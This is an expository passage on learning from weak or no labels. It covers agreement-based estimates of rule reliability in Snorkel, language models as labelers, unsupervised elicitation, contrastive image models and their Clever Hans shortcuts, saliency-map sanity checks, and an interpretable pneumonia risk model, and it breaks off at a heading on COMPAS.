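A rule that tosses a coin has a reliability of 0. Now multiply the votes of two rules. Since *Y*² = 1,

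vote₁ × vote₂ = (vote₁ × *Y*) × (vote₂ × *Y*).

If the rules make their errors independently, the average of the product on the right is the product of the averages, so

average of (vote₁ × vote₂) = reliability₁ × reliability₂.

The left side contains no true answers, so anyone with the votes can compute it. If one rule is 90% accurate and another is 80% accurate, both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 2%. They agree on 74% of cases and disagree on 26%, so the average product of their votes is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, which equals 0.8 × 0.6.

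One product can't tell us two reliabilities, but three rules give three products. Adding a rule that is 70% accurate, with a reliability of 0.4, gives 0.48 for the first and second rules, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. Multiplying the two products that involve the first rule and dividing by the other one leaves the square of the first rule's reliability:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 = 0.8².

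The same step for the other rules gives 0.6 and 0.4, so we recover accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% from votes alone. Fu, Chen and colleagues built this shortcut into a labeling system in *Fast and Three-rious* (2020). The 2016 version instead searches for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable. On tasks with a fairly simple structure, the shortcut was 170 times faster on average than earlier methods.

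But 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. Rules that are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate have reliabilities of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, which give the same three products. More votes would not help, because rules that are usually wrong agree with each other just as often as rules that are usually right. Parisi, Strino and colleagues resolve this in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) by assuming most predictors are better than random. This is a safe assumption for rules that experts write in good faith, but the data can't establish it.

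The estimates determine how much each vote counts. If yes and no are equally common and all three rules vote yes, the probability of yes is 98.8%. If the best rule votes yes and the other two vote no, it is only 49%, because those votes are almost as likely when the answer is yes (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054) as when it is no (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056). The model trains on these probabilities instead of firm answers, so it learns little from a case where the rules are split.

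### When one rule copies another

Suppose the third rule copies the second, so that both are 80% accurate and always vote the same way. The products are now 0.48, 0.48 and 1. The formula gives the first rule a reliability of

√(0.48 × 0.48 / 1) = 0.48,

which corresponds to an accuracy of 74%. The copying pair gets a reliability of 1, or 100% accuracy. The method has taken the pair's votes for the truth and graded the best rule by how often it agrees with them. The resulting labels follow the pair and are 80% accurate, so the researcher would have done better to use the first rule alone.

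Studying these votes more carefully would not reveal the mistake, because if yes and no are equally common, two perfect rules and an independent rule that is 74% accurate would produce exactly the same pattern. Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example with ten rules. Five are independent and 99% accurate, and the other five copy one another and are no better than a coin toss. If all ten are assumed to be independent, the best fit to the votes puts the copies at 100% accuracy and the good rules at 50%.

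Agreement between rules is evidence of their accuracy only when their errors are independent. The derivation assumes that the truth is the only common cause of their votes. Anything else that influences several rules' votes is a confounder, like the size of a country, which affects both its number of storks and its number of births.

Exact copies of a rule are easy to avoid, but partial copies are common. Ratner and colleagues saw users write slight variations of the same text pattern, or rules that drew on overlapping databases. Snorkel searches the votes for pairs of rules that seem to depend on each other and allows for this when it estimates their accuracies. This can work when there are enough other rules to compare them with, but in the example with three rules, discounting the copy leaves two rules and one product, which is too little to find either accuracy. Parisi and colleagues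 analyze a "cartel" of predictors that all aim at the same wrong answer, and their method also works only if the cartel is small enough.

### How well the labels worked

Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel on four tasks that involve finding facts in text. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of correct facts that it finds. The baseline was a database lookup for three tasks and an older set of text patterns for the fourth, which used health records.

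| Task | Baseline | Weighted rules alone | Network trained on the rules' labels | Network trained on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 17.6 | 33.8 | 54.1 | not tested |
| Pain in health records | 72.2 | 74.9 | 81.4 | not tested |
| Chemicals causing diseases | 29.4 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 15.4 | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

Rough rules did about as well as hand labels on the two tasks where both were available. Most of the improvement over the baselines came from having more rules and training a network on their combined votes, with only a small part coming from estimating each rule's reliability. When Ratner and colleagues trained the same networks on a plain average of the votes instead, scores fell by 0.5 to 5.5 points. *Data Programming* had found a similar average gain, 2.34 points, from using estimated reliabilities rather than a hand-tuned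 order in which the first rule to vote decides the label. Snorkel's users also develop their rules with a small set of hand-labeled examples, so only the reliability estimates are made without true answers.

Ratner and colleagues also ran a workshop in which 14 biomedical researchers, most of them new to Snorkel, wrote rules for the task about married couples. The seven-hour day of lessons included two and a half hours for writing the rules. Networks trained using their rules scored 30.4 on average, compared with 20.9 for networks trained on seven hours' worth of labels from paid crowd workers. Scores depended heavily on who wrote the rules, ranging from 12.0 to 48.7, and even the best was below the 54.2 achieved with the full set of hand labels.

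The developers ran these tests on their own system, and other evaluations have had problems too. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) complain in *Stronger Than You Think* that benchmarks for weak supervision often use simplistic tasks or badly written rules, so the results may not apply to real projects.

### Language models as labelers

People without programming skill can label data by asking a language model questions instead of writing rules in code. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) treated each question as a labeling rule and fed the answers into existing weak supervision software without changing it. By 2026 the technique was common. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) cites a finding that ChatGPT labels text at least as well as crowd workers on several tasks, and other work that trains smaller classifiers on such labels. *DALL* (2026) uses language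 models more cautiously, only to help correct labels and improve rules, because fully automatic labels are often unreliable or inconsistent. It cites a study in which small models became better labelers than GPT-3.5 after learning from a small number of expert labels.

The agreement method is also still in use. *SALUS* (2026) applies it to tests of whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. The official answers in these tests are sometimes wrong, and checking them takes an expert. Its rules check a query's results, its structure, and how well it matches the question, and the method estimates each rule's accuracy from how much the rules agree.

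The assumption that labelers make independent errors fits language models poorly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Their errors were substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models. Replacing three mediocre labelers with three excellent ones may therefore produce better labels but worse estimates of how good they are. Pooling judgments can still help. *CARE* (2026), which tries to allow for confounders when combining several models' verdicts, cites a system that merged the judgments of three small models and outperformed a single much larger judge on ten benchmarks.

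### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without both rules and human labels. They start with unlabeled claims, such as proposed solutions to math problems, and search for a set of true and false labels that maximizes

*α* × (sum over examples of ln P(label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions),

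where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. To compute the first part, they show a language model all the other labeled examples and record the probability it gives to the label in question. For the second, they use simple constraints, such as that two different answers to one problem can't both be true.

The search typically starts from eight random labels. At each step the program picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the total, though less often as the search goes on, so it can correct early mistakes.

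Llama 3 models trained on the resulting labels judged math solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on true labels. On a test of common misconceptions, they scored 90.9% and 92.0% respectively. For choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the search reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary human labels. Labels from GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model, gave lower accuracy than the search on all three tasks.

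Wen and colleagues at first thought these results were too good to be true, so one of them replicated the findings with different code and a different model. They also checked whether the models simply learn well despite bad labels. They corrupted the true labels at random until these were only as accurate as the labels from the search, and models trained on the corrupted labels did worse. Wen and colleagues suspect that the labels from the search work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in those labels are far from independent. If the model applied a mistaken idea consistently, the resulting labels would predict one another very well, just as the copying rules agreed perfectly.

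*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such searches work anyway. It treats the most coherent set of answers as the one with the shortest description when encoded using the original language model. Preferring short descriptions is a standard guard against fitting noise, but how well it works here depends on how accurately the model learned about the world from its training text.

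Wen and colleagues designed one task to make the method fail. They labeled a poem as better whenever it mentioned the sun, but prompted the model only to pick the better of two poems. The search did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. On the helpfulness task, the search without the contradiction count almost always gave every example the same label, since identical labels are perfectly predictable even though they are useless.

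The method also did worse than good human labels in a more realistic test. Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model, a model that scores replies, based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 comparisons, it was less accurate on average than one trained on human labels for the same data. Chat assistants trained with the two reward models scored about the same overall, but the assistant whose reward model used no human labels was weaker at math and coding.

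The task is harder when another idea is more prominent in the model than the one people want. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including a variant of the search that needs less computation, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One data set contained political statements that could be sorted by factual accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods did well when prompted for leaning and badly when prompted for accuracy, because they picked up leaning in both cases. No method was reliable on this problem, on data with very few examples of one kind, or on questions without a definite answer.

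### The readable table and the unreadable network

Snorkel's estimates are as easy to read as the weights for the fossil teeth, because each one belongs to a rule that a person wrote and can look up. The task about chemicals and diseases had 33 such rules. The estimates can still be wrong, as they were for the copying pair, and checking them requires a few examples with known answers. If a rule rated at 100% is really 80% accurate, about 20 of its votes on 100 hand-labeled examples will be wrong, and even one wrong vote shows that the rating is too high.

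The table also doesn't explain the network trained on the labels. Ratner and colleagues describe a sentence about "weakness after magnesium administration" in a patient with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. All 33 rules abstained, but the network correctly classified the sentence as saying magnesium was the cause. It must have learned something from other sentences that isn't in the rules, but its weights have no names to show what that is.

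The gap is wider still in their test on lung X-rays. The rules searched radiologists' written reports for signs of abnormality and used them to label the images, much as captions can be used to label photographs. The network was given only the images. It scored 72.0, compared with 76.2 for a network trained on hand labels, on a scale where guessing gets 50 and a perfect score is 100. Someone with the complete table would know which phrases in the reports produced the labels, but not which parts of an X-ray the network relied on.

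The search for consistent labels produces only the labels, without a table of rules. People can read the labels one at a time, and Wen and colleagues write that people still need to check whether a model has understood an instruction as intended. That is difficult when the model is better at the task than they are. In one experiment, models had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Training on labels from the search gave 79.7% accuracy, while human annotators reached about 60%, so the annotators could not have reliably found the remaining errors by reading the posts.

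## Image models trained without labels

The X-ray network in the Snorkel tests got its labels from radiologists' reports, but most pictures come without a report. Contrastive learning can use pictures that have no report. It makes two altered copies of each picture and trains a network to give copies of the same picture similar vectors and copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. People then build classifiers for many tasks on these vectors, so a shortcut the network learned can end up in all of them.

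### Matching two copies of a picture

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a widely imitated version of contrastive learning. To make each altered copy of a picture, SimCLR cuts out a random rectangle, enlarges it to full size, distorts the colors and adds some blur. A network turns each copy into 2,048 numbers, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns those into 128. Training compares these 128-number vectors by their cosine, as researchers do with word vectors.

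Suppose one copy has a cosine of 0.9 with its true partner, and 0.1 and 0.0 with copies of two other pictures. SimCLR divides each cosine by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 0.5, the results are 1.8, 0.2 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00, which add up to 8.27. The true partner's share is 6.05/8.27, so the network gives the right match a probability of 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. In general,

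loss = −ln [ e^(*s*/*τ*) / Σ e^(*s*ₖ/*τ*) ],

where *s* is the cosine with the true partner, *τ* is the temperature, and the sum covers every candidate, including the partner. This is the loss of a next-word predictor with pictures in place of words. A batch of 4,096 pictures gives 8,192 copies, so each copy has one partner and 8,190 rivals.

To test the vectors, Chen and colleagues froze the network and trained a simple classifier on top of it with labels from ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their largest network reached 76.5% accuracy, which matched a standard network trained entirely with labels, but it had about 16 times as many weights. A SimCLR network of the standard size reached 69.3%.

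Getting better at the matching task does not always produce better vectors. When Chen and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of correct matches rose from 87.8% to 90.5%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 59.7%. A network can evidently find the right match in ways that help little with recognizing objects.

### What the alterations teach

A network trained to match two crops of the same photograph can probably do so by comparing their colors, which are usually similar. Chen and colleagues showed that counting the pixels at each intensity is enough to tell pictures apart. If cropping is the only alteration, a network could match two crops of a cow in a meadow by the green of the grass and learn nothing about cows. They conjectured that networks use this shortcut, and distorted the colors to block it. Raising the distortion from an eighth of full strength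 to full strength improved accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

Although nobody labels the pictures, whoever chooses the alterations decides which differences the network learns to ignore. Distorting the colors trains it to disregard color, which is useful for sorting cars from trucks but harmful for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. Chen and colleagues measured how much information this training removes by adding rotation to the alterations and training another network to work out from the vectors how far each picture had been turned. That network was right 67.6% of the time when it used the 2,048 numbers that a SimCLR network produces before the projection head, but only 25.6% of the time when it used the head's output, and guessing gets 25%. This is a good reason to discard the head after training,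 as SimCLR does.

Later work found that these choices matter less with more data. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) used the training method of DINOv2, a label-free model from Meta. They kept only fixed-scale crops and hidden patches, and still reached 84.0% on ImageNet after training on a larger version of ImageNet. In another variant, they applied the same color changes to all copies of a picture, which added variety without training the network to ignore color. This variant also scored well above 80%. They conclude that alterations help mainly by adding variety to the training data.

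They also found that the full set of alterations can make a model perform worse. On one collection of chest X-rays, a model trained with the full set scored 72.5, while one trained with only fixed-scale crops scored 74.2. But on traffic signs, dropping the color changes and blur lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.3%. People still have to decide what the vectors are for, and even plain cropping relies on the assumption that different parts of a picture belong together.

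### Captions and curated collections

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, replaces the second copy of a picture with its caption. According to *How many labels do you need?* (2026), it learned to match images with text across 400 million pairs. The model can classify a photograph without labeled examples by comparing the photograph with descriptions such as "a photo of a tow truck". The captions are a form of weak supervision, and they determine which features are useful to learn. For example, a network that can read a shop sign in a picture has a better chance of finding the caption that names the shop.

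Label-free models have since caught up with caption-trained ones on many tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights that classifies whole pictures about as well as CLIP's successors and does much better at detailed tasks such as outlining objects. It learns by matching a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of its own. Given one crop of a picture, it predicts the teacher's output for another crop. It also predicts the teacher's vectors for hidden patches, much as a language model predicts a missing word. Training doesn't compare the right match with wrong ones, but an extra term in the loss pushes the vectors of different pictures apart. *Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer* (2026) notes that recent models increasingly combine matching across crops with predicting hidden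 patches.

DINOv3 uses no labels or captions, but people selected its training data. The team used DINOv2's vectors to group about 17 billion public Instagram pictures by content, then sampled evenly from the groups to get 1.689 billion. They added pictures that resembled those in chosen research collections, and spent 10% of the training steps on ImageNet alone. In a shorter test run, a model trained on this mixture scored 87.0% at identifying species in nature photographs, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the unselected pool. People had gathered ImageNet's pictures to illustrate a thousand named classes, so even without the labels, the data still reflects some of their judgment.

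Long training also made the vectors for individual patches worse for outlining objects. This began after about 200,000 steps, because unrelated patches grew more alike, even though classification of whole pictures kept improving. To fix this, Siméoni and colleagues used Gram anchoring, which takes the dot product of every pair of patch vectors in a picture and penalizes the squared difference between the resulting table and the network's table from an earlier stage of training. As with word vectors, the individual numbers in the patch vectors can still change without altering the dot products.

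Researchers are still working on this problem. *CODI* (2026) reports that its training method beats Gram anchoring by 2.9 points at outlining objects in a comparison of small models. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that preserving relations within one picture does not guarantee that the same object gets matching vectors in two pictures. DINOv3 was still in use in September 2026, when *UltraBench 2* (2026) included it as a strong general model in a comparison on ultrasound scans.

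### Similar for the wrong reasons

In early 20th-century Germany, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts. Machine learning researchers now use the horse's name for models that get the right answer by a shortcut. Labels can cause such shortcuts, as when a model for pneumonia patients treated asthma as a good sign. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models also learn shortcuts without labels. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the work, according to BIFOLD, the team's institute in Berlin.

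The preprint's first experiment was to build a COVID-19 detector under conditions like those of the early pandemic, when few scans were available. The dataset combined 2,597 chest X-rays from an American archive, all taken before the disease existed, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed COVID-19. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions, turned each scan into a vector. A simple classifier built on these vectors scored 88.6% in the preprint's test, the average of its accuracy on positive scans and its accuracy on negative scans.

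The classifier got every archive scan right, but it gave false alarms on 40% of the GitHub scans without COVID-19, a serious weakness that the average hid. That was ten errors on only 25 scans, so the true rate is uncertain. Kauffmann and colleagues could see this difference because they knew where each scan came from. To find its cause without using that information, they traced the similarity between scans back to the pixels.

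### From a similarity score to pixels

The BiLRP method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a neuron's output among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. That technique then divides each share the same way among the neurons in the layer below, and continues until every share is assigned to part of the picture.

Suppose this gives the following result for one number in the vectors of two truck pictures. In the first picture the number is 3, of which 2 comes from a logo and 1 from the truck. In the second it is 4, with 3 from a logo and 1 from the truck. This number adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the dot product of the two vectors, and multiplying out shows where the 12 comes from:

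(2 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 6 + 2 + 3 + 1.

The 6 comes from the two logos, the 2 and the 3 each come from a logo in one picture and the truck in the other, and the 1 comes from the two trucks. BiLRP adds up such products over all the numbers in the vectors and draws lines between the patches that contribute most. Here, the thickest line would connect the logos.

For pairs of COVID-positive scans, the lines connected text-like markings on the images instead of anything in the lungs. The classifier also treated markings in the upper right corner as evidence against the disease. Those markings were typical of the archive, which supplied most of the negative scans. Negative scans from GitHub had different markings, and Kauffmann and colleagues think this is why the classifier mistook so many of them for positives. They did not erase the markings and repeat the test, so their evidence is the maps and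 the pattern of errors.

### Logos and fishermen

Kauffmann and colleagues then examined CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, another method that matches altered copies. They call all of these models unsupervised, although CLIP and PubMedCLIP learned from captions. For each model, they used ImageNet photographs to build one classifier for eight kinds of truck and another for sixteen kinds of fish. They compared these models with a network of the same design trained on labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

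| Model | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner of both photographs. To test whether the logo affects CLIP's answers, the researchers pasted a similar one onto every truck picture. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, and 55.1% of its errors were other trucks that it classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for each of the other models. This is strong evidence that the logo does affect CLIP's answers, because the researchers changed nothing else in the pictures.

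The fish results are harder to interpret. The maps showed that all three models relied on the person holding the fish. CLIP used the face, and the other two used the body. After Kauffmann and colleagues reweighted the pictures to make a person's presence less of a clue to the kind of fish, Barlow Twins did much worse on pictures with people. But SimCLR scored about the same with people as without them, so its drop from 82.2% does not show that people caused its errors. The kinds of errors are more informative. Over 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors assigned a fish to one of the six classes that most often include people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained on labels.

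Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph. A person in the center is likely to appear in both crops, so the models can match them without recognizing the fish. Faces and text help CLIP match an image to its caption. This explanation fits the differences between the models, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of the method from those of the data.

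### Removing the shortcut

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to repair CLIP by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. A feature map is the grid of activations that one small filter produces across a picture. Removing five of them raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original pictures almost unchanged, at 85.2%. Removing only one raised accuracy with logos to 83.8%. Removing twenty gave 81.2% both with logos and on the original pictures, which was worse than removing five.

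This ablation changes the shared vectors, so it could help every classifier built on them. It could also harm a classifier that needs to read text, such as one for shop signs. Removing a part is riskier still if it has several uses, like a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

The same approach worked on a simpler kind of unsupervised model, which looks for defects in factory products. One such model, D2Neighbors, compares a new picture with pictures of products without defects and adds up the squared differences between their pixels. Faint noise can outweigh a real defect in this sum. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a difference of 0.1 at every pixel adds about 502, as much as a defect that changes 502 pixels by 1. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out fine noise, D2Neighbors missed 26% of defects instead of 4%, and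 its F1 score fell from 92 to 80. The maps had shown that the model relied partly on fine detail in the background, which the new method removed. Blurring every picture before training and testing raised the F1 score to 93.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported such effects in unsupervised models before Kauffmann and colleagues, who say they are the first to show them. Every model in the 2020 study used a shortcut in at least some cases, and combining several models reduced the problem.

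### What a heat map can and cannot show

Maps like these, known as heat maps or saliency maps, show which parts of a picture the network relied on, but not how it used them. A bright patch over a logo does not show whether the network responds to the letters, the sharp edges or the position in the corner. An investigator could find out by moving the logo or replacing it with a plain shape. A person also has to recognize that a logo is irrelevant to trucks, or that a mark on an X-ray is not a symptom.

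A map can also look convincing without depending on the model at all. A program that traces edges will outline a truck neatly, whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. A map that describes what the network learned should change when the learned weights are gone. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that, in this test, the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights. A related test checks whether the original network's maps differ from those of a second network trained on shuffled labels.

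*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, even a random network's map may outline it, since there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the randomization test, because its maps highlighted the object each network had to name and differed from those of a random network. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) likewise found that every method tested passed the randomization test on a simple artificial task.

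Some newer methods also pass the randomization test on real photographs. The maps in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) changed substantially when the researchers randomized the weights. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but the map could still be wrong about which pixels mattered. For most networks, nobody has a correct map to compare it with, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges. The best evidence that CLIP relies on logos therefore comes from adding logos to the pictures and removing feature maps from the network. Those results hold whether or not BiLRP's maps are accurate.

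## A readable pneumonia model and a secret court score

Kauffmann and colleagues had to work out after training what CLIP relied on. People can avoid some of that work by choosing, before training, a model whose parts they can read. One such model estimates how likely a pneumonia patient is to die, and anyone who has it can look up how much each fact about the patient counts. COMPAS, a program that American courts use, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, but the company behind it keeps secret how much each fact counts. Both models depend on records of what happened to other people.

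### A sum of curves

In the mid-1990s, a large medical project compared several kinds of machine learning for deciding which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit and which it can safely treat as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of the project's data sets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The data set covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and contains 46 facts about each, such as age, temperature and blood test results.

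Their model is a generalized additive model, which gives each fact its own curve and adds up the results:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

Logistic regression, an older method, uses the same sum but makes every curve a straight line. In this model, a curve can take almost any shape. The training algorithm builds the curves from many small decision trees. Each tree splits the patients by a single fact, such as being over 66, and corrects some of the error that remains. The algorithm then searches for pairs of facts that reduce the error further. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, including age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among the rest, risk rose with age. The whole model fits into 56 plots, 46 for single facts and 10 for pairs.

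The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying. A risk of 10%, which is close to the average, gives ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else about a patient adds up to zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever scores at least −2.20 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, and her risk is

1/(1 + e^0.85) = 0.30.

The plots are readable because, except in the ten pairs, changing one fact about a patient moves the score by the same amount regardless of the patient's other facts. In a neural network, the effect of age could depend on all the other facts at once, so no single plot could describe it.

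Caruana and colleagues compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. They measured accuracy by AUC, which for pneumonia is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
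|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Sum of curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Sum of curves with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to read, yet they did no better than the curves, except for a negligible lead on the second task. The table doesn't include neural networks, but those of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, so they may have been slightly more accurate than the curves. On another pneumonia data set from the same project, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

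### Why asthma appeared to lower the risk

According to the model, pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than those without it. A program that learns readable rules had found the same pattern in the 1990s. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern arose because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

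Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die at home, but hospitals put them all in intensive care and only 5% die. The records contain the 5%, so the model lowers the risk score of patients with asthma by 0.85, the difference between the two groups' log-odds of death, ln(0.11/0.89) and ln(0.05/0.95). Its forecast is correct as long as hospitals keep treating asthma this way. But if a hospital used the forecast to decide whom to send home, it could send home patients with asthma, 20% of whom would die without intensive care.

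The researchers in the 1990s decided that their neural networks, although the most accurate models they had, were too risky to use on patients. They could think of several ways to correct what a network had learned about asthma, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried more about patterns they had not found. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home, and nobody would have noticed. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

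The sum of curves is just as simple to edit. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. Retraining the model without the asthma column would be less reliable, because the curves for related facts, such as wheezing, could change to pick up some of the same pattern. To redraw the term, someone must decide how much asthma should add to the score, which is hard to estimate from the records because few asthma patients in them went without intensive care.

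Reading the model exposed the correlation, but a misleading correlation looks the same on a plot as a real protective effect. People recognized this one as misleading because they knew about asthma and how hospitals treat it.

Other curves are harder to judge. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appear to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get earlier or more aggressive care, but they want further investigation before anyone edits the curves. Risk jumps at about age 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's habits or health insurance. It jumps again at 86, which may reflect how doctors treat the very old or may be an accident of the data. The curve for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the data contain no patients with a recorded rate in that range, so the flat stretch doesn't show that these rates are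 equally safe. Hospitals had apparently entered a zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured.

In a talk on medical machine learning, Caruana (2017) argued from this work that hospitals should not use a model until an expert can understand and edit it, even if the model was trained on a million patients and reaches an AUC of 0.95.

That is harder with a larger model. The model for hospital returns uses 3,956 facts about each patient and has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to study plot by plot. Caruana and colleagues therefore looked at the largest terms for individual patients. The model gave one patient a 93% chance of returning. The four largest terms used counts of the patient's hospital stays over a lifetime and over the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Together they added 1.11 to the score, which triples the odds. But a stay last month appears in all four counts.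 The data don't fully determine how to divide the 1.11 among the terms, so a reader can't conclude much from the size of any one of them.

### Evidence about the world

The asthma term was in plain view and still misleading. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) distinguishes understanding how a model works from using it to understand something in the world, as scientists often do. She argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents, is the main limit on understanding the world this way, and that being unable to see inside the model matters less.

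Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for people of two races. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbors are of the other kind, and eventually the board is segregated, although no coin needs a majority of its own kind nearby. Anyone can follow every step, but the model shows only that segregation could arise this way. To explain a real city, researchers also need evidence about why people there move. Researchers didn't test this until many years later, and they found limited support.

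Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to read. One identifies melanoma from skin photographs. Doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so she thinks the network can help explain why a doctor should take a biopsy, at least for patients with white skin, who supplied most of the training pictures. Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 diseases. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes unexpectedly badly, which its developers suspect is because doctors test for diabetes at routine checkups, so having had the test reveals little. This suggests that for other diseases the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which reflect what a doctor suspected rather than what causes the disease.

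The last network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people identified as gay or straight. Given five pictures per person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that it can't explain the origins of sexual orientation, however well it predicts. The three networks are equally opaque, so she attributes the differences in what we can learn from them to the evidence available from outside the networks.

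She explains why reading the asthma term was not enough, but she understates how much reading it contributed. Knowledge of intensive care settled the question about asthma only after somebody had seen the rule and found it strange. Investigators could have searched a neural network for such patterns by changing one fact at a time and watching the prediction, and they would probably have found the asthma pattern. Finding patterns that involve several facts would take many more tests, since 46 facts form 15,180 groups of three.

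Sullivan accepts that a model explains very little if people know only its inputs and outputs. She believes that knowing how a network was trained, and having rough checks such as saliency maps, is enough to avoid this problem. That seems optimistic, because some popular saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomized the network's weights.

### A score the defendant could not check

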